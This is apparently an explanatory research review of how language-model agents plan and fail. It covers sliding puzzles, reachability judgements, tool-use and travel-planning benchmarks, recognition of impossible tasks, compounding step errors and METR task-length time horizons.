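Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with their original names. For a user, getting no answer is very different from getting a plan that does not work. LAMA returns nothing when it runs out of time, and every plan it does return is valid, whereas a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many of the 115 failures were invalid plans, but they mention that some runs reached a limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so some of the failures may be missing answers.

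Two studies separate the kinds of failure in sliding puzzles, where numbered tiles slide into a blank space until they are in order. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 puzzles on a 3 × 3 board, without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, but solved only 30% even with a prompt that demonstrated a search method. GPT-5-mini solved at most 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini 2.5 Pro's most common failure was an illegal move. GPT-5-Thinking's score rose to 68% when it was given up to three more attempts, an explanation of each error and the length of the shortest solution.

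The researchers then gave the models a list of legal moves at each turn and asked only for the best one. No model solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. This result looks worse than it is, because the model saw only the current board and its last move, so it had no record of earlier positions. A single repeated position also ended the run, although a plan that revisits a position can still be valid, if wasteful.

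A year later, in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested newer models on 320 sliding puzzles with 4 × 4 boards, some with fixed obstacles. The shortest solutions had 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle, and again had no tools and had to write the whole plan at once. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 were among the strongest models available at the time.

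| Model | Valid plans | Executable, but missed the goal | Not executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 (each) | 960 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 808 | 135 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 802 | 142 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 576 | 338 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 538 | 389 | 33 |

In this experiment, about nine in ten failed plans contained only legal moves but left the tiles in the wrong place. A safeguard that only blocks impossible actions would have let all of these through. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, most often failed by including an action whose preconditions did not hold. The tile puzzle may partly explain the difference, because it has only four possible moves and one simple rule about when they are legal.

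Cheng and Ling combine the kinds of failure in one score. Let *R* be the share of plans that are executable, *Q* the share of those that reach the goal, and *E* the average length ratio among the valid plans. Their score is

SPE = *R* × *Q* × *E*.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the product is 0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558 = 0.466. The first two factors multiply to its success rate, 83.5%, and the third is low because its valid plans were often about twice as long as necessary. Longer tasks reduced *Q* more than *R*. Haiku 4.5's executable plans reached the goal 80% of the time on boards that needed 10 moves, but only 32% of the time on boards that needed 40.

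The perfect scores at the top of the table are a large advance on 2025, but they have limits. Cheng and Ling chose boards that can be solved with every move bringing a tile closer to its place, so the models never had to move a tile away from its target to make progress, as many ordinary sliding puzzles require. The strongest models also rarely found the shortest plan, although the prompt asked for it. Astra did so in 27% of attempts. On a separate set of boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, all three models again solved everything, but Astra used 71 extra moves on average and Opus 5.5 used 99. Even with 960 successes on 320 boards, the true error rate could be almost 1% if each board counts as one independent trial.

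### Judging one step and judging what is reachable

A single success rate may combine abilities that improve at different speeds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for this pattern using ACPBench Hard, a test that breaks planning into eight kinds of question with 130 items each. Some questions concern a single step, such as which state follows an action. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any sequence could make a certain fact true, or which facts must become true at some point in every valid plan.

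The researchers analysed the answers with a method from educational testing. Its basic form gives each model *i* one ability θᵢ and each question *j* one difficulty *b*ⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. A version with two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity:

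*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − *b*ⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − *b*ⱼ₂).

Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first term and a 10% chance on the second will answer correctly less than 10% of the time.

The first ability, which mostly concerned single steps and checking a given plan, improved a great deal with larger models and longer reasoning, while the second, which concerned what is reachable, barely changed. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 93% of questions about checking a plan, 76% of those about the next state, 57% of those about whether facts are reachable, and 7% of those about whether actions are reachable. The two abilities do not separate perfectly, since the model also scored only 39% on listing every applicable action, a task the analysis assigns mainly to the first ability.

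Another experiment suggests that the model could make some use of search results but was bad at carrying out the search. When the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of what was reachable, its score on reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce such a list, its score dropped to 35%, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or searched it incorrectly.

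This finding is directly relevant to unsolvable tasks, because saying that no valid plan exists requires judging what is reachable. If it holds more widely, models will improve faster at writing plans than at recognising when none exists. But Huang and colleagues tested only openly available Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with at most 27 billion parameters. They note that larger proprietary models might behave differently, and the sliding puzzles provide no evidence on this point, since all of them had solutions.

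Another recent test suggests that even the strongest models plan unevenly. *MindTopo* (2026) covers reasoning and planning about spatial relations such as enclosure, order and knots. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on its planning tasks, 49.8%. It solved 81.9% at the easy level, where people solved 99.9%, and 17.7% at the hard level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had narrowly beaten the best classical planner on the competition tasks, averaged 4.2%. The two tests measure different skills, so the low score does not cast doubt on the high one. But a developer who wants to know how often a model will plan correctly in a new field has to test it there.

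## How agents fail when they use tools and act step by step

An agent seldom starts with a complete description of its task. It has to find out what is true, choose among its tools and deal with the effects of its earlier actions, and it can fail at any of these. GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 77.5% of a set of planning tasks when it wrote the whole plan first, but only 40% when it acted step by step. Newer models plan much better, but in a July 2026 test of trip planning, GPT-5.6 met every requirement on fewer than half of the feasible trips.

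### The same tasks, offline and online

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared working offline with working online on their 50 tasks, which cover hospital beds, Blocksworld, Logistics, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and a data centre that assigns traffic to servers. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Each model attempted every task offline with six kinds of prompt and online with three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

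Offline, the model received the rules, the starting state and the goal in English, then returned either a complete plan or a verdict that the task was unsolvable. Online, it had nine tools. Seven provided information, one carried out a single action, and one ended the episode with a claim that the goal had been reached or was unreachable. Any inapplicable action immediately ended the episode as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that online agents would do better if the environment only reported the error, but the offline test was equally strict, since one inapplicable action makes a whole plan invalid.

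These are the shares of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Offline, plain prompt | Offline, best of six prompts | Online, best of three designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o did best offline when the prompt told it to reason step by step before writing the plan. It scored 37.5 points lower online than it did offline with that prompt, and 17.5 points lower than it did offline with the plain prompt. All four models did worse online on either comparison. The individual figures are rough because there were only 40 tasks, with one attempt at each. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 40% runs from 25 to 55%.

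The percentages are also a poor guide to what agents can do now. All four models are old, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers chose them because others had developed the prompts and agent designs under test for models of that kind. Their proof, mentioned earlier, that working online is in principle never harder than working offline is more durable, because the proof does not depend on the model.

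### Why the environment is not to blame

The proof turns any offline planner into an online agent that does at least as well. The agent works as follows:

1. Make *c* inspection calls that together reveal the rules, the objects, the starting state and the goal.
2. Pass this description to the offline planner, which writes a plan π without touching the environment.
3. Carry out the |π| actions in order.
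4. Submit.

If π is valid, every action is applicable when its turn comes, because the environment starts in the same state and follows the same transition function γ as the offline test. The last action then reaches the goal. If π is invalid, the planner would have failed offline as well. The agent therefore succeeds whenever the planner does, as long as it can afford the calls:

*c* + |π| + 1 ≤ *K*,

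where *K* is the number of calls that the environment allows. In these tests, four inspection calls were enough, and *K* was three times the length of the shortest valid plan, with a minimum of 20. A task that needs 15 actions thus allowed 45 calls, of which this agent would use 20. Every valid plan that the models wrote offline would have fitted within the limit.

So the environment did not limit GPT-4o to 40%. But the proof assumes that the tools reveal everything and that only the agent changes the environment, conditions that few real workplaces guarantee. It also does not show which part of the agent is at fault. The researchers suspect that agents commit too early, acting one step at a time before they have a complete plan.

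Sun and colleagues partly tested that explanation. They ran three models on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use tests, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, once directly and once with a written plan first. Writing a plan improved the score in five of the six comparisons, but usually only slightly. On τ²-bench, GPT-4o's average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.56, while Qwen3-VL-235B's rose from 0.47 to 0.58. Early commitment is therefore probably only part of the problem.

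### Acting without looking

Most of the failed online episodes ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. In one of the server tasks, two servers share some traffic, and the goal is to run all of it on the first server and switch the second one off. An agent fails if it switches off the second server while that server still has traffic, because a server must be empty before it can be switched off. A valid plan takes the traffic off the second server, assigns it to the first along with some traffic that is still waiting, and then switches the second one off.

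The agents had a tool that displayed the current state, and their instructions advised them to use it when unsure. They checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. They averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks per episode, and in 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never checked the state.

An agent can succeed with a low rate of looking. GPT-4o solved the server task with eight calls and looked at the state only once, before the first of its four actions, for a rate of 25%. Only the agent changes anything in these tasks, so an agent that reads the starting state and tracks its own changes doesn't need to look again. The agent in the proof would also look only once.

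The 58% is therefore more worrying than the 7.3%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that looking too little explains why agents did not catch their mistakes, but not why they did worse than offline planners, which cannot look at all. This argument is not quite fair to the agents, because an offline planner has the full starting state in its prompt, whereas an agent that never looks may have only a short summary of it. Not looking would be even riskier in a real hospital, where other people also move patients and dirty beds.

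### Six types of planning error

Sun and colleagues tested newer models on more varied work. Their Agent Planning Benchmark, published in June 2026, draws on web and desktop tasks and on records from a live agent platform. Its 4,209 cases are of five kinds:

- In 1,109 cases, the model writes a whole plan, including the tools it would use.
- In 900, it sees the first part of a correct record and predicts the next one to three actions.
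- In 1,500, the list of tools also contains irrelevant ones.
- In 300, a tool has broken.
- In 400, the task is impossible.

The tools never run, so a plan counts as "correct" if the judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, rates it sound.

The researchers tested 12 models, all older than the current generation. GPT-5 produced a correct whole plan most often (74.5%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (71.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (64.1%), while GPT-4o scored 19.5%. Gemini 3 Pro was best at predicting the next steps, with 80.1% to GPT-5's 77.4%, but it graded its own answers, so this small lead is weak evidence that it is better.

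Every model did better on next steps than on whole plans. This need not contradict the finding that agents do worse online, because the record in the next-step cases is always correct up to the point where the model takes over. The model never has to recover from its own mistake or choose what to look up. Even so, accuracy fell as the number of steps to predict rose from one to three.

A plan may contain several of the judge's six types of error, and the percentages are shares of all plans or predictions:

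| Error type | What goes wrong | GPT-5, whole plans | GPT-5, next steps | GPT-4o, whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Misreads what the user wants | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Completeness | Omits part of the task or stops too early | 2.9% | 0.8% | 33.5% |
| Constraint | Breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4% | 5.9% | 43.7% |
| Logic | Puts steps in an impossible order or omits what they depend on | 6.3% | 16.3% | 36.4% |
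| Tool use | Misunderstands a tool or its inputs | 2.3% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Hallucination | Relies on a tool, fact or result that does not exist | 3.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% |

The logic type is the closest to an unmet precondition. But Sun and colleagues have no formal description of the tasks, so, unlike VAL, they cannot confirm that a particular action was inapplicable.

### Irrelevant tools and broken tools

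Real agents often have many more tools than a task needs. Sun and colleagues measured the effect by repeating each of 150 of the whole-plan tasks with two, four, six, eight and ten extra tools. The extra tools looked related to the task but could not help with it. In a task about analysing a company's shares, for example, one fetched the company's logo and another its executives' biographies.

With extra tools available, GPT-5's share of correct plans fell 22 points, from 77.3% to 55.4%, the largest drop among the 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 7, while two of the weaker models gained a point. Extra tools did less harm when the model only had to predict the next steps, a task on which GPT-5 lost 7 points.

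Part of GPT-5's drop comes from the scoring rule, which required the judge to count any use of an extra tool as an error, even if it only wasted time. GPT-5 used extra tools 115 times across the 750 enlarged tasks. If each use spoiled a different plan, the rule would explain about 15 of the 22 points. The other seven or so must come from plans that went wrong in some other way, which suggests that a longer list of tools also makes the rest of the plan worse.

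When a tool was broken, the model received an error message and could use a substitute with a different name. GPT-5 switched to the substitute 76% of the time and GPT-4o 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24% of cases.

### Travel plans and everyday constraints

Everyday requests involve constraints that nobody writes in PDDL. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches nearly four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and other details, then writes a day-by-day plan. Scripts check the plan against up to 13 rules. Eight are common sense, such as that every hotel must exist and each stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. Five come from the request, such as the budget or a refusal to fly. For each request, people wrote a plan that passes every rule, so every task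 can be solved.

The results depend heavily on whether one counts rules or plans. Let *P* be the set of plans, *C*ₚ the rules that apply to plan *p*, and *k*ₚ the number of those rules that it passes. Then

pass rate per rule = Σ *k*ₚ / Σ |*C*ₚ|,

pass rate per plan = (number of plans with *k*ₚ = |*C*ₚ|) / |*P*|.

A plan that passes 12 of its 13 rules contributes 12 passes to the first rate and nothing to the second. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the original tests, had these results on 1,000 requests:

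| Measure | Agent searched for information | Researchers supplied the information |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered a plan | 93.1% | 100% |
| Common-sense rules, per rule | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Common-sense rules, per plan | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Conditions in the request, per rule | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Conditions in the request, per plan | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| All rules, per plan | 0.6% | 4.4% |

None of the other four models produced a plan that passed every rule when they had to do their own searching. They are all long out of date, so these scores are now only of historical interest.

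The agents gathered too little information. For a seven-day trip, the reference plans used an average of 4.0 flight searches, but GPT-4-Turbo noted the results of only 0.8 on average, then left details out or made them up. Agents also repeated failed searches. The records cover 2022, and an agent that began with the wrong date would get no results and then try the same date again.

Even with all the information in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo often broke rules that apply to the whole trip. It stayed within budget in 25 to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, and met minimum-stay rules in 29 to 37%. An agent that plans one day at a time can easily break such rules, because a hotel chosen for Tuesday may violate its minimum stay if the traveller leaves on Wednesday.

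The 0.6% figure underestimates the share of valid plans. A valid plan only has to respect the stated constraints, but the scripts also fail any plan that visits the same restaurant twice, which the request does not forbid and many travellers would not mind.

### Newer travel tests

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and stricter test. It contains 800 requests, 533 of them possible and 267 impossible, and a consistent set of invented flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. Answers are scored by fixed rules, not by a model. Each possible request has a reference plan with a perfect score, which shows that the rules can be satisfied.

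The researchers tested 15 models, but none from Anthropic, which does not offer its models where they worked. GPT-5.6, which now has successors, produced a plan that met every requirement for 46.2% of the feasible requests. Kimi-K2.5 was second with 17.1%, the median was 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova-Pro scored zero.

GPT-5.6's plans failed mostly because they missed needs that travellers implied but did not state. When a request mentions that the traveller has a disability or is bringing children, the scoring rules require suitable facilities in each city. GPT-5.6 failed to provide them in 53.7% of the requests where this applied, a failure that could leave a wheelchair user in a hotel without a lift. It passed every other requirement at least 86.7% of the time. Its share of valid plans, 46.2%, would be higher if only stated constraints counted, but no higher than about 86%, the share of its itineraries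 that a traveller could physically follow.

Weaker models failed at more basic things. Between 13% and 94% of plans, depending on the model, scheduled two places on the same day without enough time to travel between them. The agents had a free tool that calculated travel times exactly as the scoring rules did, so they either did not use it or did not act on its results. This resembles the server task, where much older models neglected the state check.

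Two other travel tests partly support these findings. In *Trip+* (2026), where users change their minds during the conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at producing feasible plans that met explicit conditions, but the best score for satisfying a simulated user was only 0.52, from GPT-5.4. *TravelEval* (2026) reports only marginal gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on some measures of plan quality. The gain was much larger on the Agent Planning Benchmark, where GPT-5 wrote almost four times as many correct plans. This difference is a reason not to assume that a newer model is better at every kind of planning.

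There is less evidence on scheduling. NATURAL PLAN, an older test, covers meetings and calendars as well as trips. Qi and colleagues note that every model tested on it scored below 5% on trips to ten cities.

### Recognising that no plan exists

An agent that attempts an impossible task wastes effort and may make changes along the way. The older models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues rarely recognised such tasks. They could declare a task unsolvable, but did so in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), 22 of them offline and 10 online. One easy task, in which the robot's grippers could never pick up a ball, accounted for 13 of the 22 offline successes. The models recognised the other nine tasks offline only about 4% of the time.

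The models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. When they said a task was unsolvable, they were nearly always right, but their failure to say so was no evidence that a plan existed. In the online setting, about nine in ten of the unsolvable tasks they failed to identify ended with an inapplicable action.

Newer models refuse more often, but it depends on what makes the task impossible. Sun and colleagues used 100 tasks of each of four kinds, and these are the shares that each model refused:

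| Why the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements conflict | 80% | 65% | 72% | 78% |
| A necessary tool is missing | 75% | 65% | 16% | 30% |
| The image or video is missing | 89% | 16% | 53% | 64% |
| Other information is missing | 40% | 43% | 19% | 39% |

In one task of the last kind, the user asks the agent to update a Twitter profile with words the user mentioned in a phone call. The agent has no record of the call, so it should ask or refuse. All four models usually carried on, although they stopped most of the time when instructions conflicted. GPT-4o refused conflicting requirements almost as often as GPT-5, so the ability to refuse them has not simply improved with each generation. The standard prompt for whole plans also includes a sentence telling the model that the task is solvable. If the researchers kept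 that sentence for the impossible tasks, it would have discouraged refusals.

GPT-5.6 did far better on the impossible trips, correctly refusing 97.0% of them. Qi and colleagues gave credit only if the agent also identified the cause, which was a named place or car type that does not exist, a direct flight that nobody operates, or a budget below the lowest possible cost. The median score across models was 84.3%, compared with 6.6% on possible trips. GPT-5.6 booked the destination in 99.6% of single-city trips, so it was not refusing everything.

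These rates differ so widely partly because some impossible tasks are much easier to recognise than others. A search for a hotel that does not exist returns no results. A budget that is too low is harder to detect, but an agent can fail to find a cheap enough plan and guess that there is none. In Blocksworld or a hospital, each action may be possible on its own, and the agent has to work out, without an empty search result as a clue, that no sequence of actions leads to the goal. The 97% rate is encouraging for tasks where a failed search reveals the problem, but it is weak evidence about tasks that require reasoning over every reachable state. That ability improved least with model size in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

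### Which failures are most common

The ranking of failure types varies between agents. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, inapplicable actions ended 67% of the online attempts at solvable tasks. In another 12%, every action was applicable but the agent missed the goal or ran out of calls. Offline, 55% of the plans contained an inapplicable action, and only about 6% were executable but missed the goal.

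In the Agent Planning Benchmark, broken constraints were the most common error in whole plans for 11 of the 12 models, usually followed by logic errors or unfinished tasks. When models predicted only the next steps, logic errors were the most common for all 12, and misused tools generally came second. In GPT-5.6's travel plans, the most common error was failing to meet needs that the user had not stated, followed by including impossible journeys within a day.

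Stronger models seem to make fewer mechanical errors, and their remaining errors tend to be overlooked requirements. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, logic errors in whole plans fell by 83%, but broken constraints fell by only 62%. Similarly, among the models that Qi and colleagues tested, the weakest failed on nearly everything, while the strongest failed mainly on unstated needs. Blocking impossible actions would therefore catch only some of newer models' errors, as with the sliding puzzles.

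Counting errors shows where a plan failed, but not why. VAL can identify the first inapplicable action exactly, but not whether the model lost track of the state, misread the rule or confused two objects. The Agent Planning Benchmark sorts errors into six types, but this sorting depends on how Gemini 3 Pro interpreted each plan. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers and sorted the failures they describe into six broader groups, including faulty tool calls, broken constraints and poor coordination between agents. These groups follow the stages of an agent's work, so they also show where failures occur more than why.

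Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence of cause. When Xie and colleagues supplied all the information, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 0.6% to 4.4%. Poor searching clearly caused some failures, but more than 95% of plans still failed when the model didn't have to search, so the main weakness was in combining the constraints. The Agent Planning Benchmark similarly isolates the effect of distraction by adding tools. Qi and colleagues can rule out impossible scoring standards as a cause of failure, but they ran all 15 models in the same agent design with at most 15 calls per task, so some models might have done better with another design.

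Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models with three agent designs and found that the choice of model affected success far more than the design. Average online success ranged from 5 to 37% across the models, but only from 19 to 23% across the designs. One design stored lessons from the agent's errors and another added a second model call to criticise each action, but neither beat the simplest design with any model.

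## How small error rates add up over long plans and repeated runs

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 50-step plan only about 61% of the time, if every step is equally risky and the agent never recovers from an error. Some real agents do recover, and some do worse on a step simply because it belongs to a longer task, but the calculation is still a useful starting point. It also helps with two questions that a single success rate doesn't answer: whether an agent that succeeded today will succeed again tomorrow, and how many tests it takes to show that it rarely fails.

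### From steps to plans

If each of *n* steps independently succeeds with probability *p*, and any error ruins the plan, the whole plan succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps until the plan's chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | about 6,900 |

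For an *n*-step plan to succeed with probability *s*, each step must succeed with probability *s*^(1/*n*). For a 50-step plan to work 99.9% of the time, each step must work about 99.998% of the time, which allows about one error in 50,000 steps.

People usually cite this formula as a reason for pessimism about long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability *s* is

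*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*,

which grows very quickly as *p* approaches 1. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible plan ten times as long.

### What the formula leaves out

Errors often cluster in certain tasks, so the formula gives too low a completion rate. Suppose an agent gets 100% of its steps right on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half, for an average of 99%. It completes (1 + 0.98⁵⁰)/2, or 68%, of its 50-step plans, compared with the 61% the formula gives. If all its errors fell in one task in a hundred, it would complete 99%.

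Recovery can help even more. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the 50-step plan succeeds 95% of the time. But some errors cannot be repaired. In the hospital domain described earlier, no action could bring back a patient the agent had discharged.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because the error rate may grow as the work goes on.

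### Carrying out a given plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan without having to write one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word of the plan, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it had nothing to decide.

Nearly all of the seven small open models in the first experiment got the first turn right but soon began making errors. For the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

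The length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes might explain this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the small models still did worse than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But even the large models got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors probably continues with another error.

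Self-conditioning matters little for validity when a single error makes a plan invalid, because the plan has already failed before self-conditioning begins. Validity then depends on how accurate the model is when all earlier steps are correct. Self-conditioning mainly makes recovery less likely and further mistakes more likely, which is serious when each mistake changes a real database.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

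Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps under the *p*ⁿ formula. All of these models now have successors, and adding numbers is much simpler than choosing among many possible actions. However, self-conditioning also appeared in three more realistic agent tests.

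### The same steps in a longer task

The formula assumes that a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting value *x*₀ and two lists of numbers, and had to calculate *x*ₖ = *a*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ at each step. Every 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Zhao gave 100 such pairs to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, and ran each task eight times.

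The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short tasks but only 573 of 800 runs of the long ones, although those steps were identical. In a repeat with different settings, steps 19 to 24 went wrong 1.8% of the time when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the effect came from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

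Failures also became more frequent as runs went on. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step runs with no errors was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the failure rate from the first 24 steps had stayed constant.

When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value of step 24, the error rate returned to that of a short task. A developer could therefore split a long plan into parts, as long as something checks the result each part passes on. Both models are small and the tasks are pure arithmetic, so we can infer little about the size of the effect in the best current agents. The effect is still a good reason not to calculate the success rate of long tasks from a *p* measured on short ones.

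### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. This is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the agent runs. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each agent attempts each task several times. METR (2026) fits the results with the curve

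P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports that a simpler curve fits about as well. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a human would need. The agent's success rate is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it, and the 99.9% horizon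 about 1/700.

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, but it has since become much too high:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's estimates from February 2026. After METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the model had nearly exhausted the supply of hard tasks.

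None of these models is current. METR published its newest results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that the exponential trend continues, though models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

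The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than real work, and the difference may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's method are 33 times OpenAI's own 80% horizon for its internal work, and 41 times Google's.

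### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant rate with a standard formula from survival analysis,

P(success) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ),

where λ sets the time scale and κ shows how the failure rate changes. A κ of 1 means a constant rate, and a κ below 1 means a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis.

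But the failure rate can also seem to fall because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks, and on the other half has a constant 50% chance of surviving each hour. It will solve 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would drop from 75% at one hour to 56% at two hours and 42% at three. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Unless the curve is fairly steep, it cannot rule out a mixture of constant rates either.

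METR's tasks seem to be mixed in this way. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range.

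Repeated runs provide a better test of whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, the probability that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the probability that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total time is the same. If the rate rises during a task, both short runs should be more likely to succeed than the long one, because they avoid the riskier second hour.

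In METR's data, error rates generally rise as a task goes on. Zhao compared runs made at different times and found results inconsistent with a constant or falling rate for all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release, and for three of the five that could be compared in the second. The evidence from the second release is considerably weaker when limited to tasks for which METR timed people directly. A more basic problem is that the test assumes the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao's arithmetic experiments show that this can be false, so longer tasks may simply be harder from the start.

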